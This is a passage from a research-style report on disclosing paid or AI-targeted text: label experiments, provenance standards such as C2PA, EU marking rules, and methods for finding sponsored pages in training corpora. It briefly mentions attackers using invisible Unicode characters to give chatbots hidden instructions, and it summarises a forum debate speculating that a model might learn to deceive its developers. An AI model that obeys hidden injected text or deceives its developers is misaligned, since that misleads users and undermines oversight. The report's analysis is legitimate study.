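| 2 | Unlabelled | Measures the full effect of the praise |
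| 3 | Begin with a neutral sentence as long as the label | Checks whether any added sentence matters |
| 4 | Begin with "Paid for by" and the brand's name | Tests the label |
| 5 | As in version 4, plus labelled reviews of other brands that independent text contradicts | Tests whether the model can learn to distrust the label |
| 6 | End with the label | Tests a footer |

The models should have at least a billion parameters, since smaller ones showed no noticeable difference in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would measure how often each model recommended the promoted brand, before and after post-training. They should also test whether the model could report that the praise was paid for, because a model might do so and still recommend the brand.

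The experiment would need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two rates near 50 percent, researchers need about 4/*d*² independent comparisons in each group. Graf and colleagues' planted text shifted brand preferences by 19 points before post-training. If a label halved that shift, researchers would need about 440 comparisons per version to have that chance of detecting the effect. After post-training, the shift was at most three points in their larger models, and detecting a label's effect if it halved a three-point shift would take almost 18,000 comparisons per version. Researchers would also need several training runs per version to rule out chance differences between models. This would be expensive for a university but not for a large AI company.

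### Labels that a chatbot reads while answering

With retrieval, the model could discount the claim, pass on the disclosure or do both, provided that its extraction software hasn't removed the label.

Models are not very good at discounting unreliable sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models documents from sources of varying quality and told them to ignore the unreliable ones. None did so consistently, although reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better when sources conflicted. A common error was to identify a source as unreliable early in the reasoning and then gradually stop taking that into account. The models tested included GPT-4o and o3, and the best current models may do better.

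*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) shows the same weakness in a simpler setting. The researchers gave two open models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions along with another predictor's answer and that predictor's accuracy. With four options, a predictor that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than guessing, so its answer should have no influence. If the predictor is right 0 percent of the time, the model should become less likely to choose the suggested answer. Yet in both cases the two models moved substantially towards it. By analogy, a chatbot might read that a hotel paid for a review and still rate the hotel more highly because of the review.

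Passing on the disclosure would let users judge for themselves. Reputable sites disclose the commissions they earn from affiliate links, but Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, reports that these disclosures almost never reach AI answers. Pachal draws on a study by GetCited, a commercial vendor, of pages cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. About a quarter of the pages carried a commercial disclosure, and 86 percent of the answers cited at least one such page.

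No academic study seems to have counted how many disclosures never reach the model's answer. Academic work has concentrated on advertisements that the chatbot's own operator inserts. According to *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), earlier research on these advertisements found that many readers don't recognise a sponsored recommendation even when the answer discloses it.

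Pachal uses the 86 percent figure to argue against carrying the disclosures over. Nearly every shopping answer would have a label, so the label would mean little, and readers might think that the AI company had taken the money. Pachal compares asking a chatbot about air fryers to hiring a researcher, whose job includes allowing for the commercial motives of the sources. Nobody would want the researcher to just label every brochure and hand them all over. Pachal thinks it matters more whether the chatbot is loyal to its user.

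The argument is persuasive against a single label on the whole answer. If a quarter of cited pages carry a disclosure and an answer cites seven pages at random, the chance that at least one of them carries a disclosure is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87 percent. A high figure is therefore almost inevitable when answers cite many sources. But three quarters of the pages in the same data had no disclosure, so a label beside each citation would still distinguish pages with a disclosure from pages without one.

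A label would be more informative still if chatbots flagged only payments from the company they are recommending, which are presumably much rarer than affiliate links. A site that earns commission on several air fryers may not care much which one the reader buys, whereas a hotel chain that pays for a review is buying praise for itself. The comparison with the hired researcher works only if chatbots can allow for a source's motives, and the experiments on unreliable sources suggest that they often don't, even after an explicit warning. A model that fails to discount a paid review can at least tell the user about the payment, as three chatbots did for Paxpoint when Drop Site named the site.

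### Could honest labels make a model distrust its makers?

Case (d), the researcher's stories about well-behaved AIs, raises a different concern. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that text written to improve a model's character might one day worsen it. Its author calls the argument speculative, and no experiment has tested it.

The author expects capable models to recognise synthetic documents, partly because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. A model might then conclude that its makers had given it a false picture of the world because they didn't trust it. If it identified with a familiar character from fiction, the child who rebels after discovering that its parents have lied, it might learn to deceive its developers. The author recommends honest training data, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out principles without inventing facts.

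The author objects mainly to deception, which a label removes, although on this argument a label might seem to increase the risk by making the documents easier to recognise. One critic in the discussion recommends telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, and doubts that this would make them less effective. The author agrees that it would be an easy precaution.

The critic also points out that there is no evidence for the backfire effect, and thinks a model is more likely to resent later training that changes its character than early training that gave it a good one. Another commenter doubts that models are aware enough of their situation during pretraining to form such suspicions. By the time they are, the commenter argues, they will have learned from synthetic text on many subjects and will have no particular reason to object to these stories. The author replies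 that invented news about AI misrepresents the world, unlike synthetic mathematics problems.

Both sides cite Slocum and colleagues, who found that a source's credibility hardly matters. The critic thinks this finding makes it less likely that models treat synthetic text with suspicion. The author responds that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per fact, while projects such as Tice and colleagues' use billions, and that larger models may come to represent invented documents differently from real ones.

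Their experiments also show why a label's wording could matter. A note that a story is fiction, written to show how a good AI behaves, resembles the disclaimers that left plausible beliefs intact, while an instruction to pretend to be the AI in the story resembles the framing that stopped the model from absorbing the content. Researchers could test both labels on copies of the same model and measure their behaviour and their attitude to their developers.

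## Which technical standards could carry the label?

If every writer words a disclosure differently, software has to interpret each one. A standard format would let a crawler or a chatbot find the disclosure automatically. The four cases suggest that it should record who paid, who wrote the text, whether a machine wrote it, and whether the writer meant to influence AI. The most elaborate candidate is C2PA, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity developed mainly for photographs, audio and video.

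### How a C2PA record works

In version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026) describes a provenance record, or "manifest", with three parts. Assertions are statements about a file, such as which camera took a photograph or how someone edited it. A claim lists the assertions, and a claim signature protects the claim against tampering.

When a C2PA camera takes a photograph, it writes assertions about itself and adds a hash of the image. A hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes, and changing even one byte gives a completely different code. The camera lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with a secret key and stores the whole record inside the image file. Anyone can later use software to check the signature and recompute the hash. If the hash no longer matches, the image has changed since the camera signed it.

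The specification calls this use of a hash a hard binding. A soft binding tolerates more changes to the file. It can be a fingerprint that near-identical copies share or an invisible watermark in the image. If a website strips the record from a photograph, software can use the soft binding to find a copy of the record in an online repository. Slides by C2PA (2024) describe a browser that recovers lost records this way.

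Anyone can create a key and sign a record, so C2PA maintains a trust list of organisations that may issue signing certificates to makers of hardware and software. C2PA (2025) compares this system to the certificates that let a browser check a secure website.

According to the specification, C2PA should only establish whether assertions are "associated with the underlying asset, correctly formed, and free from tampering", so an assertion with a valid signature can still be false. If a contractor signed an assertion that a government's website belonged to an independent institute, the record could pass every check. Some critics doubt that C2PA is ready even for its original uses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

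The C2PA specification lists 22 types of standard assertion, including editing actions, thumbnails, time stamps and fonts. None is specifically for recording who paid for the content or its purpose. Organisations can add their own types without C2PA's approval, so a regulator could define one for sponsorship, but existing software couldn't interpret it.

### Attaching a record to text

The software company Encypher, which says it wrote C2PA's text specification, describes three methods from version 2.4 for attaching a provenance record to text in *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can hold the record, or a link to it, in the part of its code that visitors don't see. Source code and similar files can hold it in a comment. In plain text, the record becomes a string of invisible characters at the end.

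The method for web pages is easy to break. According to writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, a software library that implements it, the hash covers every byte of the stored page except an embedded record. If a publishing system changes the style of quotation marks in the code, or a delivery network removes unnecessary spaces, the hash no longer matches, even though readers see the same article. A site would therefore have to sign each page after all such processing, which would be awkward if its server inserts different advertisements for different visitors.

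The method for plain text relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode includes 256 "variation selectors", invisible characters that normally set the form of the character before them, such as a coloured heart instead of a black one. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA matches each value to a selector and writes the record as a string of them. Encypher says the record survives copying and pasting. But most selectors take up four bytes, so a 5,000-byte record would take up almost 20,000 bytes, about five times the size of a 600-word blog post.

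Unicode's maintainers object to this use of their characters. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) argues that the characters are valid but that C2PA's use of them violates Unicode's rules for variation sequences. In January 2026, the Unicode Technical Committee discussed the scheme's fragility, security and conformance and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026).

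In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software display misplaced selectors as missing characters. They were concerned about security, since an attacker can use invisible text to give a chatbot instructions that its user can't see. Missing characters usually appear as small boxes, so under this proposal a C2PA record could appear as thousands of boxes after the article. Constable (2026) announced in *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* that the next version of Unicode would clarify its rules on variation sequences. A disclosure rule that depended on C2PA's method could therefore conflict with Unicode, the standard that nearly all text software follows.

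Text would be harder to label than images even without this dispute. Suppose a 30-sentence report ends with an invisible record. If someone copies only the twelfth sentence, the record is lost. If they copy the last ten, the record survives, but its hash won't match the copied text because it covers all 30 sentences.

A label is even less likely to survive paraphrasing. When a website shrinks or recompresses a photograph, a fingerprint or watermark can often survive because the picture still looks much the same. But a chatbot can restate a report's main claim without reusing any of its phrases, so a fingerprint or watermark based on the wording may be lost.

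C2PA's implementation guidance suggests keeping records in a separate repository when a format doesn't support embedding them. Another software library, *c2pa-structured-text*, has a companion tool for fingerprinting text, according to its documentation. A fingerprint could link a reposted or lightly edited article to its record in the repository, but probably couldn't link a one-sentence paraphrase.

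### Fields for payers, writers and machines

A C2PA signature normally comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, so it doesn't identify the author. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and record a role in making the file. The predefined roles include creator, editor, publisher and sponsor. An advertising agency of the Israeli government, for example, could sign the Hanover Institute's reports as their sponsor. However, sponsors have to sign with their own credentials, so one that wants to remain hidden won't sign.

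The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, publishes codes that describe how a file was made. One code identifies content from a generative AI model, and others cover photographs and mixtures of human and machine work. C2PA uses these codes in its provenance records. The codes don't cover who ran the model or who paid for the result.

Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines, covers more of the label than any other existing standard. It has fields for an author, a publisher and a sponsor, and it incorporates the IPTC codes. It also has a type called AdvertiserContentArticle, for articles that an outside party paid to place or to have produced to its specifications. But the information is unsigned, and anyone who reposts the article can leave it out.

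Google introduced the link attribute `rel="sponsored"` in 2019 so that paid links would not count as recommendations in its search rankings. If the hotel's blogger linked to the booking page, this attribute would mark the link as paid advertising for search engines. It wouldn't name the hotel chain as the payer, and it couldn't mark praise that had no link.

Newer proposals concern AI authorship. Weekly (2026) proposed an `ai-disclosure` attribute that could label each part of a web page separately, with four values: `none`, `ai-assisted`, `ai-generated` and `autonomous`. An example on shkspr.mobi, a blog, marks a newspaper's budget investigation as `none` and the summary beside it as `ai-generated`, and names the model and the company behind it. Separate labels are useful for a page with several authors, but the investigation's label would be the same if a lobbying group had paid for it.

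The attribute is still a proposal. The web standards organisation W3C hosts the *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, which discusses such labels, but notes that community groups don't necessarily represent its members' views. The *AI-Disclosure Header* (2025), a related draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, would put the disclosure in the information a server sends with a page. The draft was due to expire in November 2025.

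### Watermarks and canary strings

A statistical watermark is a pattern in an AI model's choice of words. In a common design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at every step, and slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text by a person should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, a count that would occur by chance in only about one in 130 million texts. If an editor then replaced half the text, the count might fall to 120, which would occur by chance in about one in 430. A threshold of 120 would therefore produce too many false positives for a web-scale search. In 3.15 billion human-written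 documents, as many documents as Olmo 3's training mix contains, it would wrongly flag about 7 million.

A watermark is embedded in the wording, so it stays with copied text without needing metadata, but it identifies only the model. The company that runs the model may know which customer requested the text, but it usually won't know who paid the customer.

A canary string is a long, random identifier that an author places in a document, usually with a request not to train on it. Researchers use canary strings to keep test questions out of training data, since a developer can search for the string and remove every document that contains it. This works only if the developer cooperates and filters carefully. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a set of tests with a canary string, in GPT-4's training data.

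An ordinary canary string marks text for exclusion from training, so people who write to influence AI training have no reason to use one. But the same format would suit a disclosure, because a fixed, distinctive phrase in the body of an article is more likely than metadata to survive text extraction, and developers could find it with a simple search.

### Signals about permission

Another group of standards lets websites state what AI companies may do with their pages. With robots.txt, a website gives permission to each crawler separately. The IETF's AI Preferences Working Group wants to let websites give permission by type of use, such as search or training. Its charter, quoted in StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group*, covers preferences about how developers collect and process content for AI.

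*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft from the IETF's AI Preferences group, defines terms for allowing or restricting automated uses. A companion draft, listed in Potaroo's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, covers attaching these preferences to web pages. According to meeting minutes (IETF, 2026), the group had removed many contentious terms and was making little progress between meetings. The August version of the vocabulary, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), includes a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

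Really Simple Licensing, launched in 2025, lets a site publish licence terms for AI companies, including a price for crawling a page or using it in an answer. The only payments it covers are those from AI companies to publishers, so it has no field for a sponsor's payment to an author, such as a hotel chain paying a blogger.

Permission to train on a page is also a poor clue to sponsorship. The hotel chain, the government, the Wikipedia volunteers, the researcher and Cowen would all want AI companies to use their text. A page marked "training allowed" could come from any of them or from someone who had never thought about AI.

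### What each standard records

The table shows the information that each standard has a dedicated way to express. "Survives copying" means the information remains when a person or crawler copies only the text.

| Standard | Who paid | Who wrote | Machine-made? | Permitted use | Purpose | Survives copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA's standard assertions | No | Usually only the software or device maker | Yes, with IPTC codes | No | No | Plain-text version only, and only with the end of the text |
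| Identity assertion | Yes, if the sponsor signs | Yes | No | No | No | Same as C2PA |
| IPTC source types | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Schema.org | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `rel="sponsored"` | That someone paid, but not who | No | No | No | No | No |
| Proposed `ai-disclosure` attribute | No | The AI model and its provider | Yes | No | No | No |
| Statistical watermark | No | The AI model | Yes | No | No | Yes in long passages, but paraphrasing weakens it |
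| Canary string | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the copied part includes it |
| robots.txt | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| IETF AI Preferences | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Really Simple Licensing | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the 11 standards has a dedicated field for a text's purpose. The closest is schema.org's field for an intended audience, where a publisher could enter "AI models", but that would not disclose why the text was written. Disclosing who paid for the text is easier, since schema.org and the identity assertion can both name a sponsor, but the information in either is easily separated from the text.

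### A record for the government-funded site

Case (b), the government-funded site that looks like a think tank, shows how much the existing fields can record. Suppose a country called Northport pays a media company, which hires an American contractor to produce articles for the "Northport Policy Institute". This simplified record uses schema.org's vocabulary except in the three fields that begin with `new:`, which don't exist in schema.org.

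```json
{
  "@type": "AdvertiserContentArticle",
  "headline": "Does the Northport Treaty Make Americans Safer?",
  "publisher": "Northport Policy Institute",
  "author": {
    "name": "Example Communications LLC",
    "identifier": "FARA registration 0000"
  },
  "sponsor": "Government of Northport",
  "digitalSourceType": "TrainedAlgorithmicMediaDigitalSource",
  "new:paidThrough": "Example Media Group",
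  "new:sponsorControl": "approved before publication",
  "new:aiPurpose": "training and retrieval"
}
```

The existing fields disclose the most important fact, that Northport's government is the sponsor. They also name the contractor, give its FARA registration, and record that a generative model produced the text.

The first new field names the intermediary, such as Havas in the Hanover Institute's case. The second indicates how much control the sponsor had, which separates a commissioned article from independent research funded by a grant. The third states whether the publisher wrote the article to influence training, retrieval or both. This field should have a short list of permitted values, because free-form descriptions such as "raising awareness among digital audiences" would be hard for software to compare.

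The contractor could place this record in the page's code and sign a copy with C2PA. Others then couldn't change the sponsor's name undetected, but the contractor could still enter a false one. Since a crawler might discard both copies, the article itself should begin with a notice such as "Paid for by the Government of Northport to influence AI models. Disclosure record NPI-0412." The notice would give human readers the main facts, and a developer could use the number to find the complete record.

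### Europe's rules on marking AI-generated text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the strongest legal incentive to develop machine-readable labels for text, but it concerns machine authorship. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect that it is artificial. People and organisations that use AI to produce text informing the public about matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

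The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), an amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

In June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code to help companies comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). One section covers providers' machine-readable marks and tools for detecting them, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and the other covers the labels that people see. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has since passed a formal adequacy assessment. Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*,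 2026).

Plain text has no separate place for metadata, so how the marking duty applies to it is less clear. Constable and Hadley suggest that Unicode specialists might read the law as covering structured formats such as PDF and web pages, while regulators might expect a mark even in a plain text file. They reported in January that Microsoft would argue for excluding plain text.

The marks required by Article 50 cannot replace a sponsorship label, because they disclose the use of AI rather than payment. If the hotel's blogger wrote the praise without AI, Article 50 would not require a mark, even though readers need to know about the payment. The researcher's stories about well-behaved AIs would carry a mark even if nobody had paid for them.

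A mark on the government-funded site's report would show that a model wrote it but not that a government commissioned it. The site might not need a visible label if an employee reviewed each article and the institute took editorial responsibility. Sponsors can also avoid the machine-readable mark by hiring human writers. A developer that treated "AI-generated" as a warning of paid influence would therefore penalise many texts that have nothing to do with paid influence and miss some of the most carefully written propaganda.

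### Adoption

C2PA's members include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to AgentWiki. An allied group, the Content Authenticity Initiative, reported more than 6,000 member organisations in January 2026. But a company can join C2PA without preserving the provenance records on files that its users upload.

Many platforms re-encode uploaded images and videos, which can remove their provenance records. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social media services, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The test used only one video, so it doesn't show how often platforms strip records, and there seems to be no comparable count for text. Text probably loses its records more often, because people usually copy the words instead of uploading the original file.

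The widely supported formats, robots.txt and schema.org, are simple and benefit websites, for example by giving them control over crawlers or improving how they appear in search results. A sponsorship field offers no such benefit. When Weekly proposed the `ai-disclosure` attribute, Gandon, a researcher at the French institute Inria, asked what incentive publishers would have to use it beyond EU regulation. They would have even less incentive to use a field that names a sponsor, because an honest publisher would lose credibility by filling it in.

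## Could unlabelled text be found in a training corpus?

Publishers have little reason to name a sponsor voluntarily, so a labelling rule would work only if someone could find paid text that lacks a label. An investigator might search the live web, a public archive such as Common Crawl, or a developer's own training corpus. All three are enormous, and success depends mainly on how much the investigator knows before starting.

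### The size of the corpora

Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. The August crawl was almost the same size and covered 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About a third of the page addresses in the August crawl were new to the archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole archive at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, although that total includes many repeat visits to the same page.

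Training corpora are smaller than the archive because developers filter what they take from it. The table's figures for the older corpora C4 and RefinedWeb come from *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), the figure for RedPajama-v2 comes from *UltraX* (2026), and the figure for FineWeb comes from *FineWeb*, an account by its developer, Hugging Face.

| Collection | Pages or documents | Tokens |
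|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, October 2026 only | 2.16 billion | – |
| Common Crawl, entire archive | Over 300 billion | Probably over 100 trillion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 600 billion |
| Olmo 3's pretraining mix | 3.15 billion from the web | 5.9 trillion from all sources |
| FineWeb | – | 15 trillion |
| RedPajama-v2 | – | About 30 trillion |

A person would need 100 years, without sleeping, to spend one second on each web document in Olmo 3's mix, so any search of the whole corpus has to be automatic.

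### Why screening every page fails

If pages written for training are rare, most of the pages that automatic screening flags will be false positives, and better computers don't solve this. Suppose a corpus of 3 billion pages includes 300,000 written for training, a figure chosen only for illustration because nobody knows the real number. A detector that catches 90 percent of these pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 270,000 pages correctly and about 30 million by mistake.

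| | Pages in the corpus | Pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written for training | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| All other pages | 2,999,700,000 | 29,997,000 |
| Total | 3,000,000,000 | 30,267,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If an official spent ten minutes checking each flag, the checks would take about 2,500 years of full-time work, and ten minutes is rarely enough to find out who paid for a page.

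Catching more of the targeted pages would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 300,000, about 99 percent of its flags would be wrong, because the false alarms come from the other 3 billion pages. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 of those other pages.

A developer might still find such a detector useful. Dropping every flagged page would remove 90 percent of the text written to influence training and only 1 percent of everything else. That 1 percent would probably consist mostly of pages by honest writers with strong opinions, but a developer doesn't have to justify leaving a page out. A regulator that used the detector to send 30 million accusations, nearly all of them false, would soon lose in court.

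### Starting from known sites

Investigators can avoid most false alarms by searching a much smaller set of pages. Suppose that contracts and public filings lead them to 100,000 pages, of which 20,000 were written for training. The same detector would flag 18,000 pages correctly and 800 wrongly, so 96 percent of its flags would be right. The search would still miss most of the pages written for training, because those 18,000 are only 6 percent of the 300,000 such pages in the corpus.

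The simplest way to narrow the search is to start with a list of known websites. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, researchers took a database of state media outlets, had a language model suggest web addresses for them, and checked the addresses by hand. They extracted every page from the resulting 1,183 addresses in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. After they dropped countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million pages, or 58 million without copies repeated across crawls.

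Such a list can also measure trends. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The researchers attribute the latest jump mainly to independent broadcasters that blocked crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages over the same period, so the controlled outlets' share of all English pages grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent. The share of state media is much larger in some less common languages, reaching 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages.

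Searching a corpus for a list of outlets finds only the sites on that list. The researchers used current web addresses, so they may have missed older pages from outlets that have since changed theirs. Someone also has to decide which outlets to list and how to classify them. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled, which is why 58 percent of the American pages count as controlled. The method also misses sites with a secret sponsor, because it depends on outlets publishing under their own names.

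Links between websites can reveal related sites that nobody has listed. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* (2026) describes an experimental map of 52.9 million hosts, built only from the links between them. Hosts that link to each other end up close together, and spam networks form dense clusters. An investigator could look up one known site and examine its neighbours, or train a classifier on a few labelled examples and apply it to millions of hosts. An older method, which flags sites that link towards known spam, was better at ranking ordinary cases, but the map performed especially well on difficult spam that the older method missed.

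The map leaves out hosts with fewer than eight links, which are 81 percent of the total. A new site built for crawlers could easily be among them. A cluster is also only a reason to investigate further, because local newspapers with one owner link to each other, as do charities that work on the same cause.

Other publication patterns have the same weakness. The Hanover Institute's 100 unsigned reports in just over a week were suspicious, but a news agency publishes more than that in a day. Low readership was an important clue to the purpose of Clock Tower X's sites, but a crawl doesn't record readership. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to searching the archive, warns that its counts reflect how often the crawler captured pages, not how popular they are.

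### The DFRLab audit

In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published an audit called *Pravda in the pipeline*. It started from known propaganda networks and examined whether their pages were in Common Crawl and whether a large model had memorized them.

The researchers could use a public dashboard of the pro-Russian Pravda network's output and the English site's sitemap, a file that lists a website's pages for crawlers. They compared the page addresses from these sources with Common Crawl's records. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, although the site had grown much faster.

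Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, was less successful. Common Crawl had saved many of its pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. Paid press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript, so the crawler captured them in full.

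The researchers tested for memorization by giving a model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. They used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that hasn't been through post-training. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary on the Iraq War. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

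The test couldn't settle the question for Pravda because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Answering it would require a newer model, but companies rarely release very large models without post-training, and post-training makes this kind of test less reliable. The audit therefore shows that Pravda's pages are available to developers but doesn't establish whether any developer has trained on them.

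A successful completion strongly suggests that the model saw the text in training, but it doesn't show which site the text came from. A press release usually appears on many sites, so the model may have learned this one from a site with no connection to Glassbridge. A failed completion proves even less, since a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. DFRLab cites the failure with Reliable Russian News as evidence that a page can be in Common Crawl and never reach a model. That is possible, but the model may also have been trained on the pages without memorizing them.

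The page count doesn't justify DFRLab's claim that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single monthly crawl, they would have made up about one in 54,000 of its pages. They could have more influence on subjects that few others write about, but testing that would require a model trained on them.

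Counting a site's pages in one month's crawl can greatly understate how many are in the archive, because the crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). Pages that the crawler never fetched are missing altogether, and no later filter can recover them, as Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. A company's own crawler may still have fetched them.

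### Searching for the words

If the text has spread beyond the sponsor's own sites, an investigator has to search for its wording. Full-text indexes, which work like a search engine for a corpus, now make this practical. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The largest earlier index of this kind was about half that size and could find only exact phrases. This one can also find near matches and combine search terms.

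The team used a supercomputer and estimated that its storage hardware limited indexing to about 10,000 documents a second. At that speed, 3 billion documents would take three and a half days. A large AI company could easily afford this, so cost isn't a good reason for a developer to refuse to search its corpus.

Deciding what to search for is harder. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used lists of slurs and dangerous chemicals. Someone looking for paid text could search for a contractor's name, a slogan from a client's brief or a false claim that appears nowhere else. But a search for "on behalf of the State of Israel" would mostly find pages that comply with the law by carrying a disclosure.

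An investigator who has the sponsor's original text can search for copies of it. Waight and colleagues did this for China's state-coordinated news, using about 730,000 articles and looking for documents that shared many five-word sequences with them. Checking only known government and news sites would have missed 88 percent of the matches, so text matching is clearly the better method for text that spreads by copying.

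Searching for shared word sequences works much less well on rewritten text. Two articles can make the same argument about the same hotel without sharing any five-word sequence. Software that compares meaning could match them, but it would also match articles by independent writers who agree with the sponsor. If 50 guests praise a hotel's breakfast and the hotel pays for ten more reviews that do the same, comparing meaning can't distinguish the paid reviews from the guests' reviews.

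*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting can also defeat tests on the finished model. The paper examines how companies might hide their use of copyrighted text by training on rewritten versions, which it calls data laundering. The usual test relies on a model predicting text it has trained on better than similar text it hasn't seen. When the team fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles, the test separated these perfectly from other articles. The team then trained the model on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. Given the original of one of these and an article unrelated to the training data, the test picked the right one only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

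The model had memorized particular words, so training on the rewritten article doesn't make the original's wording much more familiar to it, although it may have learned the same facts from either version.

Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which another language model rewrites the originals in various styles and the investigator keeps the style that seems most familiar to the tested model. In their experiments, this consistently made the training text easier to detect. But the investigator still needs the originals, a set of similar texts that the model wasn't trained on, and the probability the model assigns to each word. The test conditions were also unusually favourable, because the model had just been fine-tuned on a small set of articles, and models memorise such articles far better than most of the text in a huge pretraining corpus.

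A sponsor who commissions many differently worded articles creates the same difficulty before the text reaches the developer. The developer can add to the difficulty, without meaning to hide anything, by rephrasing training text, as StepFun does with part of its corpus.

### Looking for machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text look for a style instead of particular phrases, so they can flag a page that no investigator has seen. They helped journalists examine the Hanover Institute, but only after the journalists had found the site.

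They would be much less useful for finding such sites in the first place. If one web page in ten shows signs of AI writing, as in Chavda's sample, a corpus of 3 billion pages contains 300 million such pages. Even if a machine had written all 300,000 pages in the earlier example and the detector never made a mistake, only one in 1,000 flagged pages would have been written for training. The detector would also miss text from any sponsor who hired human writers.

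### What data attribution adds

An investigator who finds a suspicious page can use data attribution to estimate its effect on a chatbot's answers. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, these methods predict what the model would have produced if the page had been missing from the training data or had counted for more or less. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without the page, but that is far too expensive to do for each page, so researchers use approximations and occasionally check them by retraining.

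Even the checks take a lot of compute. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, they took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. *dattri-LLM* (2026) tested attribution methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but used only 512 training passages of 128 tokens each. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 90 million times larger. Methods that need less compute can handle far more text. Brazilek and colleagues used one that works on corpora of more than 160 billion tokens, which is still under 3 percent of Olmo 3's mix.

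The results can also be hard to interpret. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the most influential passages don't always state the fact in the model's answer, though they do so more often in larger models. A chatbot's praise for a hotel might therefore depend more on a general travel guide than on a paid review.

Attribution also can't distinguish a paid review from a guest's sincere one, because the same wording changes the model's weights in the same way whether or not someone paid for it. It could help a regulator estimate the harm in a case already built from other evidence, if the developer supplied the model and the corpus, but it isn't a practical way to find violations.

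### Why purpose isn't visible on the page

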